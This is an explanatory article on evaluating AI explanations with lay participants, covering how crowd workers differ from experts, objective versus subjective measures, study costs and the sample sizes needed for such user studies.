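# Testing AI explanations on lay people: cost, simplified tasks and response formats

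## What human-grounded evaluation is

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations of AI systems on people who do a short, simplified task that stands in for the real use of the explanation. The participants are usually lay people, with no special training in AI or the subject of the task. Many are crowd workers, who earn a fee per task on an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. For example, a team that builds explanations for a hospital's X-ray software might ask two hundred people on Prolific to look at highlighted pictures of animals and guess how a model will label them, instead of showing the X-ray explanations to radiologists.

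The term "human-grounded evaluation" comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which divides the evaluation of explanations into three kinds. Stefanowski's *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) restates this division almost unchanged.

### Explanations of a model's output

In this field, an explanation is information that helps a person see why a model produced its output. Researchers dispute any more precise definition, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find no consensus on what counts as an explanation.

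A bank might use a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to approve or refuse loans. The classifier turns three features of an applicant (income, existing debt and time in the current job) into weights, adds them, and approves the loan if the sum is above zero. One applicant gets +0.2 for income, −0.5 for debt and −0.1 for time in the job. The sum is −0.4, so the classifier refuses the loan. The explanation is a chart of the three weights. Real models are rarely simple sums like this. For a complex model, methods such as LIME and SHAP have to estimate how much each feature contributed, and these approximations rarely capture the model's reasoning in full, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

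Weights are one form among several:

- Feature weights give each input a number for how far it pushed the output one way or the other.
- Similar examples are other cases that the model treated alike, such as three past applicants whom it also refused.
- Rules state conditions under which the model gives a certain answer, for instance "refuse if debt exceeds half of yearly income".
- Written reasons put the case in sentences, like the explanations of fact-checking verdicts that 12 Prolific participants judged for *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).
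- Descriptions of single neurons are short labels, such as "lizard", for whatever makes one unit inside a neural network respond.

A sixth form, the counterfactual, describes what would have had to be different for the applicant to get the loan. Any form that explains a single case can be used for the same decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants decided on loan requests with an AI's help. Some saw feature weights with the AI's advice, others saw a rule, and others saw three counterfactual applicants.

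Neuron descriptions differ from other explanations because they describe part of a model rather than a particular decision. Crowd workers also check these descriptions, and according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show raters the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This doesn't test whether non-experts can do anything useful with an account of a model's internals, a question that *PatchLens* (2026) notes user research has not yet addressed.

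### Three kinds of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on its intended users while they do their real task. The bank would give the chart to half of its loan officers, then compare the two halves on how many of their approved loans went bad and how long each decision took. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the chart compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped the same officers.

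*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study, in which 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, completed 3,735 case reviews, partly in a sandboxed copy of a real fraud-review system. The analysts saw a risk score and, in most conditions, a bar chart of feature weights, and decided whether each case was a risk.

Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but gives them a simpler task. The bank's chart would go to crowd workers who have never approved a loan. They would see an applicant's details and the three weights, then answer a short question about what the classifier does. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a very similar study. Online participants looked at invented applicants for a higher credit limit, including one the AI had declined, each with a chart of what had affected the score. They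 then took a quiz about two new applicants.

Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants; a researcher computes a formal measure instead. One common choice is sparsity, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculate by dividing the sum of the weights' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the refused applicant this gives 0.8 / 0.55, or about 1.46. With three features the ratio can run from 1, when only one feature has any weight, to about 1.73, when all three count equally. A lower ratio means a more concentrated explanation, which researchers assume is easier to understand. The calculation is instant and free, but it doesn't test that assumption. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such measures mainly for types of model that experiments on people have already shown to be understandable.

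Researchers test explanations on lay people partly because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. A study with lay participants can draw on a larger pool and spend less. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of radiologists, whose time is especially expensive. Abstract tasks also have a scientific advantage, because the experimenter can control other factors. For example, to find out which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, a researcher can keep the task's difficulty fixed and vary only the time allowed, which a working bank would not permit.

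The simpler experiment still has to "maintain the essence of the target application", and Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to do this among the field's open problems. The loan chart shows why it is hard. A quiz on what the classifier will decide leaves out the essence if the officers need the chart to catch the classifier's mistakes, but it may come quite close if they need the chart to tell applicants why the bank refused them. The designer therefore has to know what the explanation is for before simplifying anything. There is separate empirical evidence on whether performance on simplified tasks predicts real use.

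The boundaries between the kinds of evaluation are not always clear. Doshi-Velez and Kim count experts who do a shortened or partial version of their own task as application-grounded, so a study in which a loan officer spends twenty minutes on old files belongs in that category. Sometimes the intended user is a lay person, such as the refused applicant. A crowd worker matches her knowledge fairly well but doesn't share her stake in the answer. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners whom the explanations in a recent project were for, 29% named non-experts, 50% named experts in a field other than machine learning, and 62% named machine-learning people, with more than one answer allowed. For most of these projects, a lay participant would replace someone who knows a good deal more.

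Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples of simplified tasks. In binary forced choice, participants see a pair of explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they get the input, the explanation and the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For the loan chart, they should answer that the applicant must clear her debt, because removing the −0.5 for debt raises the sum to +0.1. Removing the −0.1 for time in the job would still leave her refused.

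### Who answers, what they do, and how they reply

The term "human-grounded" covers three decisions that a researcher can make separately. The first is who takes part, such as crowd workers, students or loan officers. The second is what they do, such as predicting, choosing, finding an error or making a real decision. The third is how they respond. In a closed format, they pick from given options, as in forced choice, multiple choice and rating scales. In an open-ended format, they answer in their own words, which someone then has to classify or score.

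The task and the response format are separate choices, though people easily confuse them because certain pairs usually occur together. For example, *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) describes a questionnaire about a model that detects students who game a tutoring program. In one part, a counterfactual simulation, participants choose from a list the one change to a student's recorded actions that would flip the model's verdict. The same task could have used an empty box, with participants working out a change for themselves. That would presumably be harder, and the researchers would have to grade the answers.

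Separating the decisions also makes results easier to interpret. Suppose crowd workers do well with the loan chart in one study and loan officers do not in another. The officers know more about lending, but they may also have had a harder task, or have had to type an answer where the workers chose between two buttons. Unless the studies differ in only one of these respects, we can't tell which one caused the difference in results.

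In a study by Stefanowski's group, the choice of participants dictated the rest of the design. The group wanted a broad public to compare three methods that highlight the parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. After a pilot study, they restricted the photographs to ten familiar animals, such as the elephant, the panda and the zebra, because people could recognise these and say which body parts mattered. They also redrew all the highlighting in one graphic style because the differences between the originals had confused the pilot group. The final survey showed up to six explanations per photograph and let respondents choose up to two favourites. It received 148 completed replies, and a method called ProtoPNet was the clear winner. Because the survey measured only people's preferences on easy animals, it does not show whether the explanations are accurate about the classifier.

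### Objective and subjective measures

That limit has to do with what the survey measured. An objective measure scores what participants get right, such as the share of loan decisions they predict correctly. Participants can get some answers right by guessing, so a score means little until it is compared with chance, which is one half when the options are "approve" and "refuse". A subjective measure records what participants report: trust, preference, satisfaction or a feeling of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, includes the sample item "I understand this decision algorithm", with which participants agree or disagree.

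This distinction is independent of the one between closed and open-ended formats. A forced choice between two explanations is closed and subjective, because there is no right answer, while a forced choice between "approve" and "refuse" is closed and objective. Trust can fall between subjective and objective, since some researchers ask participants about it and others measure how often they go along with the model. Going along is behaviour, but it isn't scored for correctness, so a participant who always agrees with the model, including when it is wrong, scores as perfectly trusting.

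Measures of subjective and objective understanding often disagree. Across the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to improve people's subjective understanding but had mixed effects on their objective understanding. Baer and colleagues found a gap between the two when they showed 200 Prolific participants a series of curves and asked them to predict which of two decisions a simulated AI had made about each. A coloured overlay marked the stretch of the curve on which the AI had based its decision, but for some groups the researchers had shifted the overlay so that it covered only part of the right stretch. Where it covered 55%, participants predicted 52.5% of the decisions correctly, barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works. With a fully correct overlay, participants predicted 69% correctly and 59% agreed that they understood.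 On average, the ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.24 or below.

In the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations consistently made even professional analysts more confident, but none of the eight ways of computing the feature weights made them more accurate than they were with no explanation. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look successful.

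### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations on people in any way. The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with humans, and after reading those, the team found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run one.

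The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation", but "study" was not on the list. It would have counted a paper as untested if the abstract mentioned "a user study" but none of the listed phrases, or if only the main text mentioned participants. Suh and colleagues concede that the search is imprecise, but say that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%.

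Counts based on the contents of the papers are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and found user studies in about 11%. The share was just under 20% at a computer-vision and a language-processing conference in 2025. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but those answers were spread over twenty different questions, so the one about user studies was probably checked no more than once or twice. An earlier review of 300 papers by Meike Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, also found user studies in one in five. A fair estimate for the main technical conferences is between a tenth and a fifth. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

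None of these figures separates human-grounded from application-grounded studies, and a paper can be counted even if its evidence is weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 do not state how many people took part. Many relied on college students even when the intended users were doctors, pilots or security analysts, and some had only two or three experts. Many also asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

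## How lay participants differ from experts

A college student who takes a doctor's place in a study usually knows less medicine and has never done the doctor's job. The student may know more about AI than the doctor, or nothing at all. Medical knowledge, job experience and knowledge of AI vary independently, so "non-expert" is a vague description. Researchers need to describe participants more exactly before they can say how a different sample would have changed the result.

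### Who counts as lay

Lay participants lack knowledge of AI, meaning how models learn and how to read their outputs, and knowledge of the subject in which the model makes decisions, such as lending or radiology. Knowledge of the particular task is separate and comes from practice. A loan officer who has reviewed applications for ten years knows which documents tend to be unreliable, while a professor of finance may not. Because people can pick up task knowledge by repetition without learning anything about AI or the subject, it does not determine whether someone is lay. It can still change how they perform, so papers should report it.

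Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, divide knowledge more finely, into formal knowledge from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. They object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert, partly because it leaves out lived experience. For example, a refused loan applicant may have no training in lending but know her own finances better than the bank does.

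Some participants are hard to classify. A computer science student who judges explanations of a medical model has training in AI, so she is not lay by this definition, but she is a poor substitute for a radiologist. She understands that a coloured overlay marks the pixels that influenced the model but can't tell whether the shadow under it is a tumour or a rib. A paper that uses such students should describe them as trained in AI but not in medicine.

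A doctor who knows no machine learning is the reverse case, and the explanation is often built for her. Her lack of AI training may matter less than one would expect. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners wanted a primer on AI. But because they had worked with other clinical technologies, they already understood that a model's output would not be perfect and could list cases to test it on. Whether a doctor knows the task depends on her speciality, since a dermatologist may not have read a chest X-ray for years.

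A crowd worker who has already done fifty similar studies is still a lay participant, since none of those studies trained her in AI or lending. But she has probably learned to look out for attention checks and to suspect that the researchers made some of the AI's advice wrong on purpose. Her practice at taking part in experiments doesn't help her review loans, and it means she may not represent people who are seeing an AI explanation for the first time.

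Whether someone counts as an expert also depends on whom they are compared with. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) points out that a radiology resident can count as the non-expert when compared with an attending radiologist. Two studies that report a difference between "novices" and "experts" may therefore have compared quite different people.

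### Knowledge that people need to spot a mistake

Someone who doesn't know a subject often can't tell when an AI system, or its explanation, is wrong. In Morrison and colleagues' example of identifying birds, an ornithologist can reject a bad answer by knowing how the male and female of a species differ, where the species lives and when it migrates. A beginner has only the photograph and what the AI says about it. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, for instance if it mentions a marking the bird doesn't have. Morrison and colleagues tested 136 people with varying experience of birds and found that incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both influenced how they relied on the AI and how well they did with it. The researchers chose birds partly because experienced birdwatchers are easier to recruit than radiologists.

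Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, directly compared lay people with professionals. They gave 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists the same eight news items from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. Participants first judged each item without AI help and then saw a truthfulness score from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had made wrong on two items. About a third saw only the score, another third also saw highlighted phrases and a readability grade, and the rest saw the score with a short written explanation.

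| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (406) | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists (27) | 88% | 89% |

The journalists' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A team that tested only crowd workers would have reported an improvement of nine points, but a newsroom that adopted the system on that evidence could have expected a gain of about one point. The AI was right 75% of the time, about as often as a crowd worker working alone and clearly less often than a journalist, so it had much less to offer people who already knew the subject.

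The groups differed more on the two items with wrong scores. Both followed the AI less on these items than on the others, but the journalists followed it much less than the crowd workers did. Schmitt and colleagues also found that the written explanations, which helped the crowd workers most, led them to trust the AI when it was wrong. People wrote these explanations, and the researchers describe them as an idealised version of what a fact-checking system might produce in future. Explanations from a working system could be less helpful.

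With written explanations, the crowd workers' accuracy no longer differed significantly from the journalists', but only ten journalists saw this version, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The groups also did not differ significantly without any explanation, in a comparison that included eight journalists. Schmitt and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations brought lay people close to expert level is therefore too strong.

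Lay people know more about some subjects than others. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the reoffending question than the tree question. For each of 32 cases, participants in the main experiments made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one of four types.

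Wang and Yin tested whether explanations help people understand a model, notice when it is uncertain, and trust it only as far as it deserves. The effects differed greatly between the two subject areas. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer account of this line of work covering three experiments, reports that many explanations provided none of these benefits when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction provided more of these benefits, even for a complex model.

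These participants were familiar with the subject rather than expert in it, and they reported that familiarity themselves. The two tasks must also differ in other ways, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason for caution about choosing an easy subject for a lay study. Respondents to the survey by Stefanowski's group already knew the animals in it, so they brought some subject knowledge to the images, as a radiologist does to an X-ray. They might get nothing from the same kind of highlighting on a lung.

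### Leniency in ratings

Beginners also tend to give explanations higher marks. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues built a system that answers plain-language questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which of its filters respond to dogs. Nine people rated its answers about a model of faces, and nine rated its answers about a model that sorts small photographs into classes such as "dog" and "truck". They rated seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Beginners gave an average of 4.17 for the face model and 4.40 for the photograph model, while experts gave 3.76 and 3.75. The widest gap was on trustworthiness for the photograph model, where beginners gave 4.43 and experts 3.60.

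This evidence is weak because so few people took part and they hardly agreed on individual answers. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated, was 0.07 for the face model and 0.06 for the photograph model. Chouman and colleagues attribute these values to experts applying a stricter standard, and note that pairs of raters were within one point of each other more than three quarters of the time.

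Scores that cluster near the top of a five-point scale will often fall within a point of each other by chance. If raters ignored the answers and gave a 5 35% of the time, a 4 38%, a 3 20% and a 2 7%, their average would be 4.0, and two raters would be within a point of each other 76% of the time. The gap between beginners and experts may well be real, but with only nine raters across three levels of expertise, one or two generous raters could have produced much of it.

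It is also unclear whether the experts judged more accurately. For the face model, beginners rated correctness at 4.29 and experts rated it at 3.63. An automatic check compared the figures in the answers with the stored measurements and found that the answers' factual accuracy was above 94%. The experts may have been too harsh, or they may have objected to something the check did not cover, such as a misleading choice of facts.

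Other studies partly support the idea that beginners are lenient. In the disinformation study, crowd workers reported more trust in the AI than journalists did, whether they saw only the score or saw highlights, but the difference was not significant with written explanations. Morrison and colleagues cite an earlier online chess experiment in which more expert players trusted the AI less, but also one in a manufacturing setting in which more expert practitioners were more accepting of the explanations. Leniency among lay people is common but may not hold for a new subject.

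Lay raters' generosity does not affect a comparison between two explanations if the same raters score both and are equally generous to each. It can mislead a team that takes an average of 4.2 from crowd workers as a sign that experts would be satisfied. It can also reverse the ranking of two explanations if lay people are generous to one style and experts to another.

### Different needs

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of difference in taste between people with and without training in AI. The study compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 workers from Mechanical Turk. Everyone took a knowledge test and answered questions about their background. The researchers admitted workers only if they had never taken an AI class and reported no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were adults aged 25 or under, and the two groups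 had similar levels of education.

Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons for each move in ordinary language. Another only announced the move ("I will move right"). The third displayed a row of unlabelled Q-values, which are the robot's learned estimates of how useful each possible action would be. These numbers show which action the robot rates highest, but not why. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, and explained each ranking in their own words.

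The workers and students did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, but they did for the other two. The workers had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that announced its moves, and the reverse was true for the robot with the numbers. The students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found the announcements easier to understand.

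The written answers suggest why. Many students thought they could use the numbers to find out what had gone wrong when a robot failed. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." Only a small minority worked out how the numbers related to the robot's actions, and even for them the numbers would have been of limited use for repairs. The workers, who had no plans to fix the robot, valued the announcements because they could check that it did what it had said it would do. Some workers were also impressed by the numbers, but because they took a display they couldn't understand as a sign of superior intelligence.

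People trained in AI therefore had their own misplaced confidence, rather than being more sceptical in general. The rankings are subjective, so they can't show which group understood the robots better. Researchers can't randomly assign people to have studied AI, so the course may not have caused the difference. Students who already like numbers may be more likely to take it.

Ehsan and colleagues gave everyone the same role. No participant could control or repair a robot, yet the students still judged the explanations as people who might have to. Telling crowd workers to imagine that they are doctors is unlikely to give them a doctor's concerns. Suresh and colleagues describe how much the concerns of physicians and patients can differ over the same medical system, though many papers would call both groups "end users". Physicians need to reconcile the system's output with their clinical expectations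 and justify their recommendations to patients. Patients need some confidence that a recommendation is valid, and may want to explain it to their families.

### What a larger sample does not change

Adding participants averages out differences between individuals, such as one rater who gives everything a 5, but not a trait that all the participants share. If lay people as a group mark half a point higher than experts, the average from ten thousand of them will still be half a point too high, with a narrower margin of error. Leniency is at least easy to correct for, because a team can ask a few experts to mark some of the same items and estimate the difference.

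Missing knowledge is harder to deal with. Even in a large crowd, a questionnaire may not pick out the people who know the subject. Schmitt and colleagues asked all their participants about their media literacy, such as how they evaluate sources, but the answers did not reveal any experts in a crowd of 406 people. Without the AI, crowd workers in the top literacy category were about as accurate as those in the bottom one, and journalists with similar scores did better.

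Recruiting more crowd workers will not show whether an explanation helps with a job that none of them wants to do. Researchers could test an explanation on ten thousand people who only want to know that a robot is working normally and still learn little about its value to an engineer.

Recruiting more journalists would make the comparison with crowd workers more precise. If accuracy varies about as much in both groups, doubling the 406 crowd workers would narrow the margin of error on the difference in accuracy by less than 2%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 27 journalists.

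### When lay people are the right sample

All of these problems arise when the explanation is meant for experts, but many products explain their decisions to lay people, such as a refused loan applicant or a reader who sees a warning on a news story. Morrison and colleagues mention iNaturalist and the Merlin Bird app, which let hobbyists and students identify wildlife and help monitor biodiversity. Testing explanations for these users only on ornithologists would be as serious a mistake as testing X-ray explanations on crowd workers.

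The disinformation study shows how such a mistake could mislead a company that wants to add the AI's scores to a news app for the general public. A test on journalists would suggest that the feature is useless, because they gained only one point, while lay participants gained nine. The test would also hide much of the danger, because journalists were far less inclined than lay participants to follow the AI when it was wrong.

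Some evidence suggests that the field already errs in this direction. Ehsan and colleagues argue that developers tend to design explanations as if users were like themselves, and cite research showing that most explanation tools in use serve AI engineers. A developer who tested the three robots on colleagues might well have concluded that displaying raw numbers makes a robot seem more intelligent than plain announcements do. The workers showed no such preference, and they found the numbers much harder to understand. Suresh and colleagues similarly complain that methods designed without a specified user often make most sense to the people who build them.

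This argument justifies lay participants only where the public is the audience, which was true of fewer than a third of the projects in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Some explanations have both lay and expert audiences. The loan chart, for example, may go to the officer who checks the decision and to the applicant who wants to challenge it, and a good result with one is not evidence that the chart works for the other.

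Even when a product is meant for the public, a crdowdsourced sample can be unrepresentative. Ehsan and colleagues excluded anyone who knew any programming, although they acknowledge that many consumers have a background in AI. Their sample also included nobody over 25. Schmitt and colleagues excluded 167 of their initial 600 participants for failing the screening questions. This is normal practice and improves the data, but a news app's real readers include people who don't pay attention.

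## What a study costs and what the money buys

The cost of participants depends on how many take part, how long each one spends, the hourly wage and the platform's fee. Participants who fail the screening questions add to this cost, because the researcher has to replace them and may already have paid for part of their time. Written answers add to the cost of the study because someone has to spend time scoring them.

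Suppose the bank's team wants usable answers about the loan chart from 200 crowd workers, in a study that takes 15 minutes and pays $12 an hour. Each person earns $3, so paying 200 people costs $600. If the team expects to discard 30% of the data, it has to recruit 286 people, which raises the pay to $858. A 20% platform fee brings the bill to about $1,030. If the 200 people also write three short answers each, and two scorers each spend a minute on every answer, scoring adds 20 hours of work.

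### Where the money goes

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, paid 80 Mechanical Turk workers $2.50 each, or $200 in all. The researchers wanted to check whether a trained program could pick out promising explanations before a researcher pays for human participants. The workers saw the height, length and price of pieces of furniture, and most also saw a score for how much each measurement contributed to the price. In a counterfactual simulation task, they then said whether a longer piece would cost more. The researchers kept everyone's data. They had expected the work to take 15 minutes, a rate of $10 an hour, but it took 21 minutes on average, including any breaks, so the workers earned about $7 an hour.

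If researchers underestimate how long a study takes, participants earn less per hour than planned unless the platform intervenes. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), a study of deceptive writing, calculated pay from an estimated completion time at £9 an hour. Prolific, the platform it used, tells researchers to pay more when people take longer than estimated. A team with a fixed budget should therefore time a few people before deciding how many to recruit.

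Written answers can cost much more. In the same study, participants received £1.50 for answering 55 questions about their beliefs, or less than 3 pence a question. Those who wrote persuasive texts received an average of 78 pence per text, almost 30 times as much, plus a 50-pence bonus per survey. The texts were probably longer than most written answers in a test of explanations, so the ratio in such a test would be smaller.

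Judging a text can cost more than writing it. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022), Saha, Hase and colleagues paid workers $0.10 to write a one-sentence explanation of the answer to a commonsense puzzle, and $0.15 to compare two such explanations. Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided, so each comparison cost $0.45 in total. The researchers also paid people to take an eight-question test before hiring them for either job, and accepted only those who got every question right.

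The fact-checking study with 12 participants, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints, was much cheaper. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, paid each person £3 for about 20 minutes, or £36 in total. For each of ten claims, each participant ranked three explanations on five qualities, such as helpfulness and coverage. Two of the explanations came from versions of a new method and one came from a baseline.

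Three people ranked the explanations for each claim, and they hardly agreed. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.1 in 16 of the 20 results that Sun and colleagues report. On average, participants ranked the new explanations above the baseline, but the largest gap in average rank was 0.22. Random rankings would produce a gap of more than 0.25 between any two explanations about one time in twenty. For £36, the researchers learned that the new explanations were probably not much worse than the baseline, but not whether they were better.

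Discarded data can add a lot to a study's cost. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people check medical information from an AI, needed 180 participants in four groups. From experience with Prolific, the researchers expected to lose a third, so they planned for 270. They recruited 275, excluded 83 and kept 192. They paid $12 an hour, but if the excluded people received full pay, each usable hour cost about $17.

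In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers hired 424 people from a pool that Prolific had already vetted, and excluded only four. They paid £15 an hour (about $20) for an average of 53 minutes, or roughly £5,700 in wages. The vetted workers may have been more careful than those in the medical study, but the two studies also had different exclusion rules, and the 83 people in the medical study include some who failed the screening. Members of the vetted pool also had experience in evaluating AI models, which is a drawback for tests on lay people because they may find an explanation easier to use than the public would.

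Crowd workers cost much less than doctors, but not necessarily much less than other staff. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) paid its in-house annotators €12.52 an hour and its Prolific workers £9 (then about €10.50), the platform's recommended rate. This saved only about a sixth per hour, and the study had to restrict its Prolific sample to people who had studied a relevant subject such as biology or nursing.

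### Random and systematic error

A larger budget usually pays for more participants. Averaging over more people evens out their individual differences but doesn't remove a leaning they all share. Suppose the bank wants to know how useful its loan officers would find the chart, on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimates this by averaging the participants' ratings. The error in that estimate combines the bias, which is the shared leaning, with a random error that depends on who takes part.

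If we square the total error and average it over many repetitions of the study, the product of the two parts averages out to zero. This leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance of an average of n independent ratings is the square of their standard deviation (SD) divided by n. Only this term shrinks as the sample grows.

In a hypothetical case, a bank can ask either 10 experts, whose ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 10, or 500 lay people, whose ratings have an SD of 20. The experts are the loan officers whose opinion the bank wants, so they have no bias. The lay people rate 5 points too high on average, as some studies have found that lay raters are lenient.

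| | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | 0 | 100 / 10 = 10 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 500 lay people | 25 | 400 / 500 = 0.8 | 25.8 | 5.1 points |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. With a million lay people, it would still be 5 points, the same as the bank would get with four experts. Lay people may also cost more. If the rating takes 15 minutes, ten experts at $150 an hour cost $375, and 500 lay people at $12 an hour cost $1,500.

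The 500 lay people would give a better estimate than the 10 experts if their bias were below about 3 points, but researchers seldom know how large the bias is. Lay people also do better if the bank only wants to compare two charts that they overrate equally. If each chart gets its own group of raters, the typical error in the difference is about 1.3 points with 500 lay people per chart and 4.5 points with 10 experts.

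### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the bank tests the chart by forward simulation. One group sees only the applicant's details and predicts 60% of the classifier's decisions correctly, and another group also sees the chart and predicts 70%. If each person answers one question, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

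The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the chart makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The second bracket adds up the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects are expensive to detect. To tell 60% from 65%, the bank would need about 1,470 people per group. The number of answer options also affects the sample size needed, because it changes how many people guess correctly.

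Most studies ask each participant several questions rather than recruiting 706 people to answer one each, because once someone has read the instructions, another answer costs only a few more seconds of pay. But a second answer from the same person usually provides less information than an answer from a new person, because one person's answers tend to be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on whether they understood the explanation.

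The furniture study by Chen and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Twenty workers saw scores from LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes. After some practice, each worker answered 15 test questions, and 69.4% of the 300 answers were correct. If the answers had been independent, the typical error of that figure would have been 2.7 points. But workers' accuracy had an SD of 28.2 points, because some had learned how to use LIME's scores and others had not. The typical error was therefore 28.2 / √20, or 6.3 points, the same as for about 53 independent answers.

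Workers who saw no explanation got 48.6% right, and their scores had an SD of 12.8 points, almost exactly what 15 coin tosses per person would produce. Their 300 answers carried about as much information as 300 independent ones, because people who are all guessing do not differ in what they know. Repeated answers from the same person add much less information when an explanation helps some people a great deal and others not at all. The sample was large enough to detect the difference between the study's two groups, but it could easily have missed a gain of 10 points.

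Under a standard formula, m answers from one person give as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) answers from different people, where ρ is the correlation between answers by the same person. In the LIME group ρ was about 0.33, so 15 answers from one worker were equivalent to 2.7 answers from different workers. A longer quiz could not have raised that number above about three.

Suppose the bank's participants vary as much as the LIME group did, need 5 minutes to read the instructions and half a minute per question, and earn $12 an hour. To tell 60% from 70%, each group would then need:

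| Questions per person | People per group | Pay per person | Total pay per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | $1.10 | $388 |
| 5 | 164 | $1.50 | $246 |
| 15 | 132 | $2.50 | $330 |
| 30 | 124 | $4.00 | $496 |

Asking five questions is the cheapest of these options. If the bank asks only one, it mostly pays people to read instructions, and if it asks 30, it pays for answers that add almost nothing.

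Repeated answers are more useful if each person works both with and without the explanation, because comparing people with themselves removes differences in general ability. But people may remember what the explanation taught them when they no longer see it. Many answers from few people can also be misleading. The 3,735 case reviews in the fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues came from only 37 analysts, so they are weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general than the same number of reviews from more analysts would be.

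### Cheaper ratings of neuron descriptions

When participants label items rather than take a quiz, researchers can also save money by choosing better items and combining the labels more carefully. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did both in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, which compared five automatic methods for describing neurons in two image-recognition networks.

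The usual test shows raters only the images that activate a neuron most, which is cheap but incomplete. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* explains that the score is the share of those images in which the described concept appears. If a neuron responds only to lizards, the description "animal" gets a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive for thousands of pictures of dogs and birds. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the neuron's activity and the concept's presence across a full set of 50,000 photographs, so a description scores well only if the neuron is active where the concept appears and inactive elsewhere.

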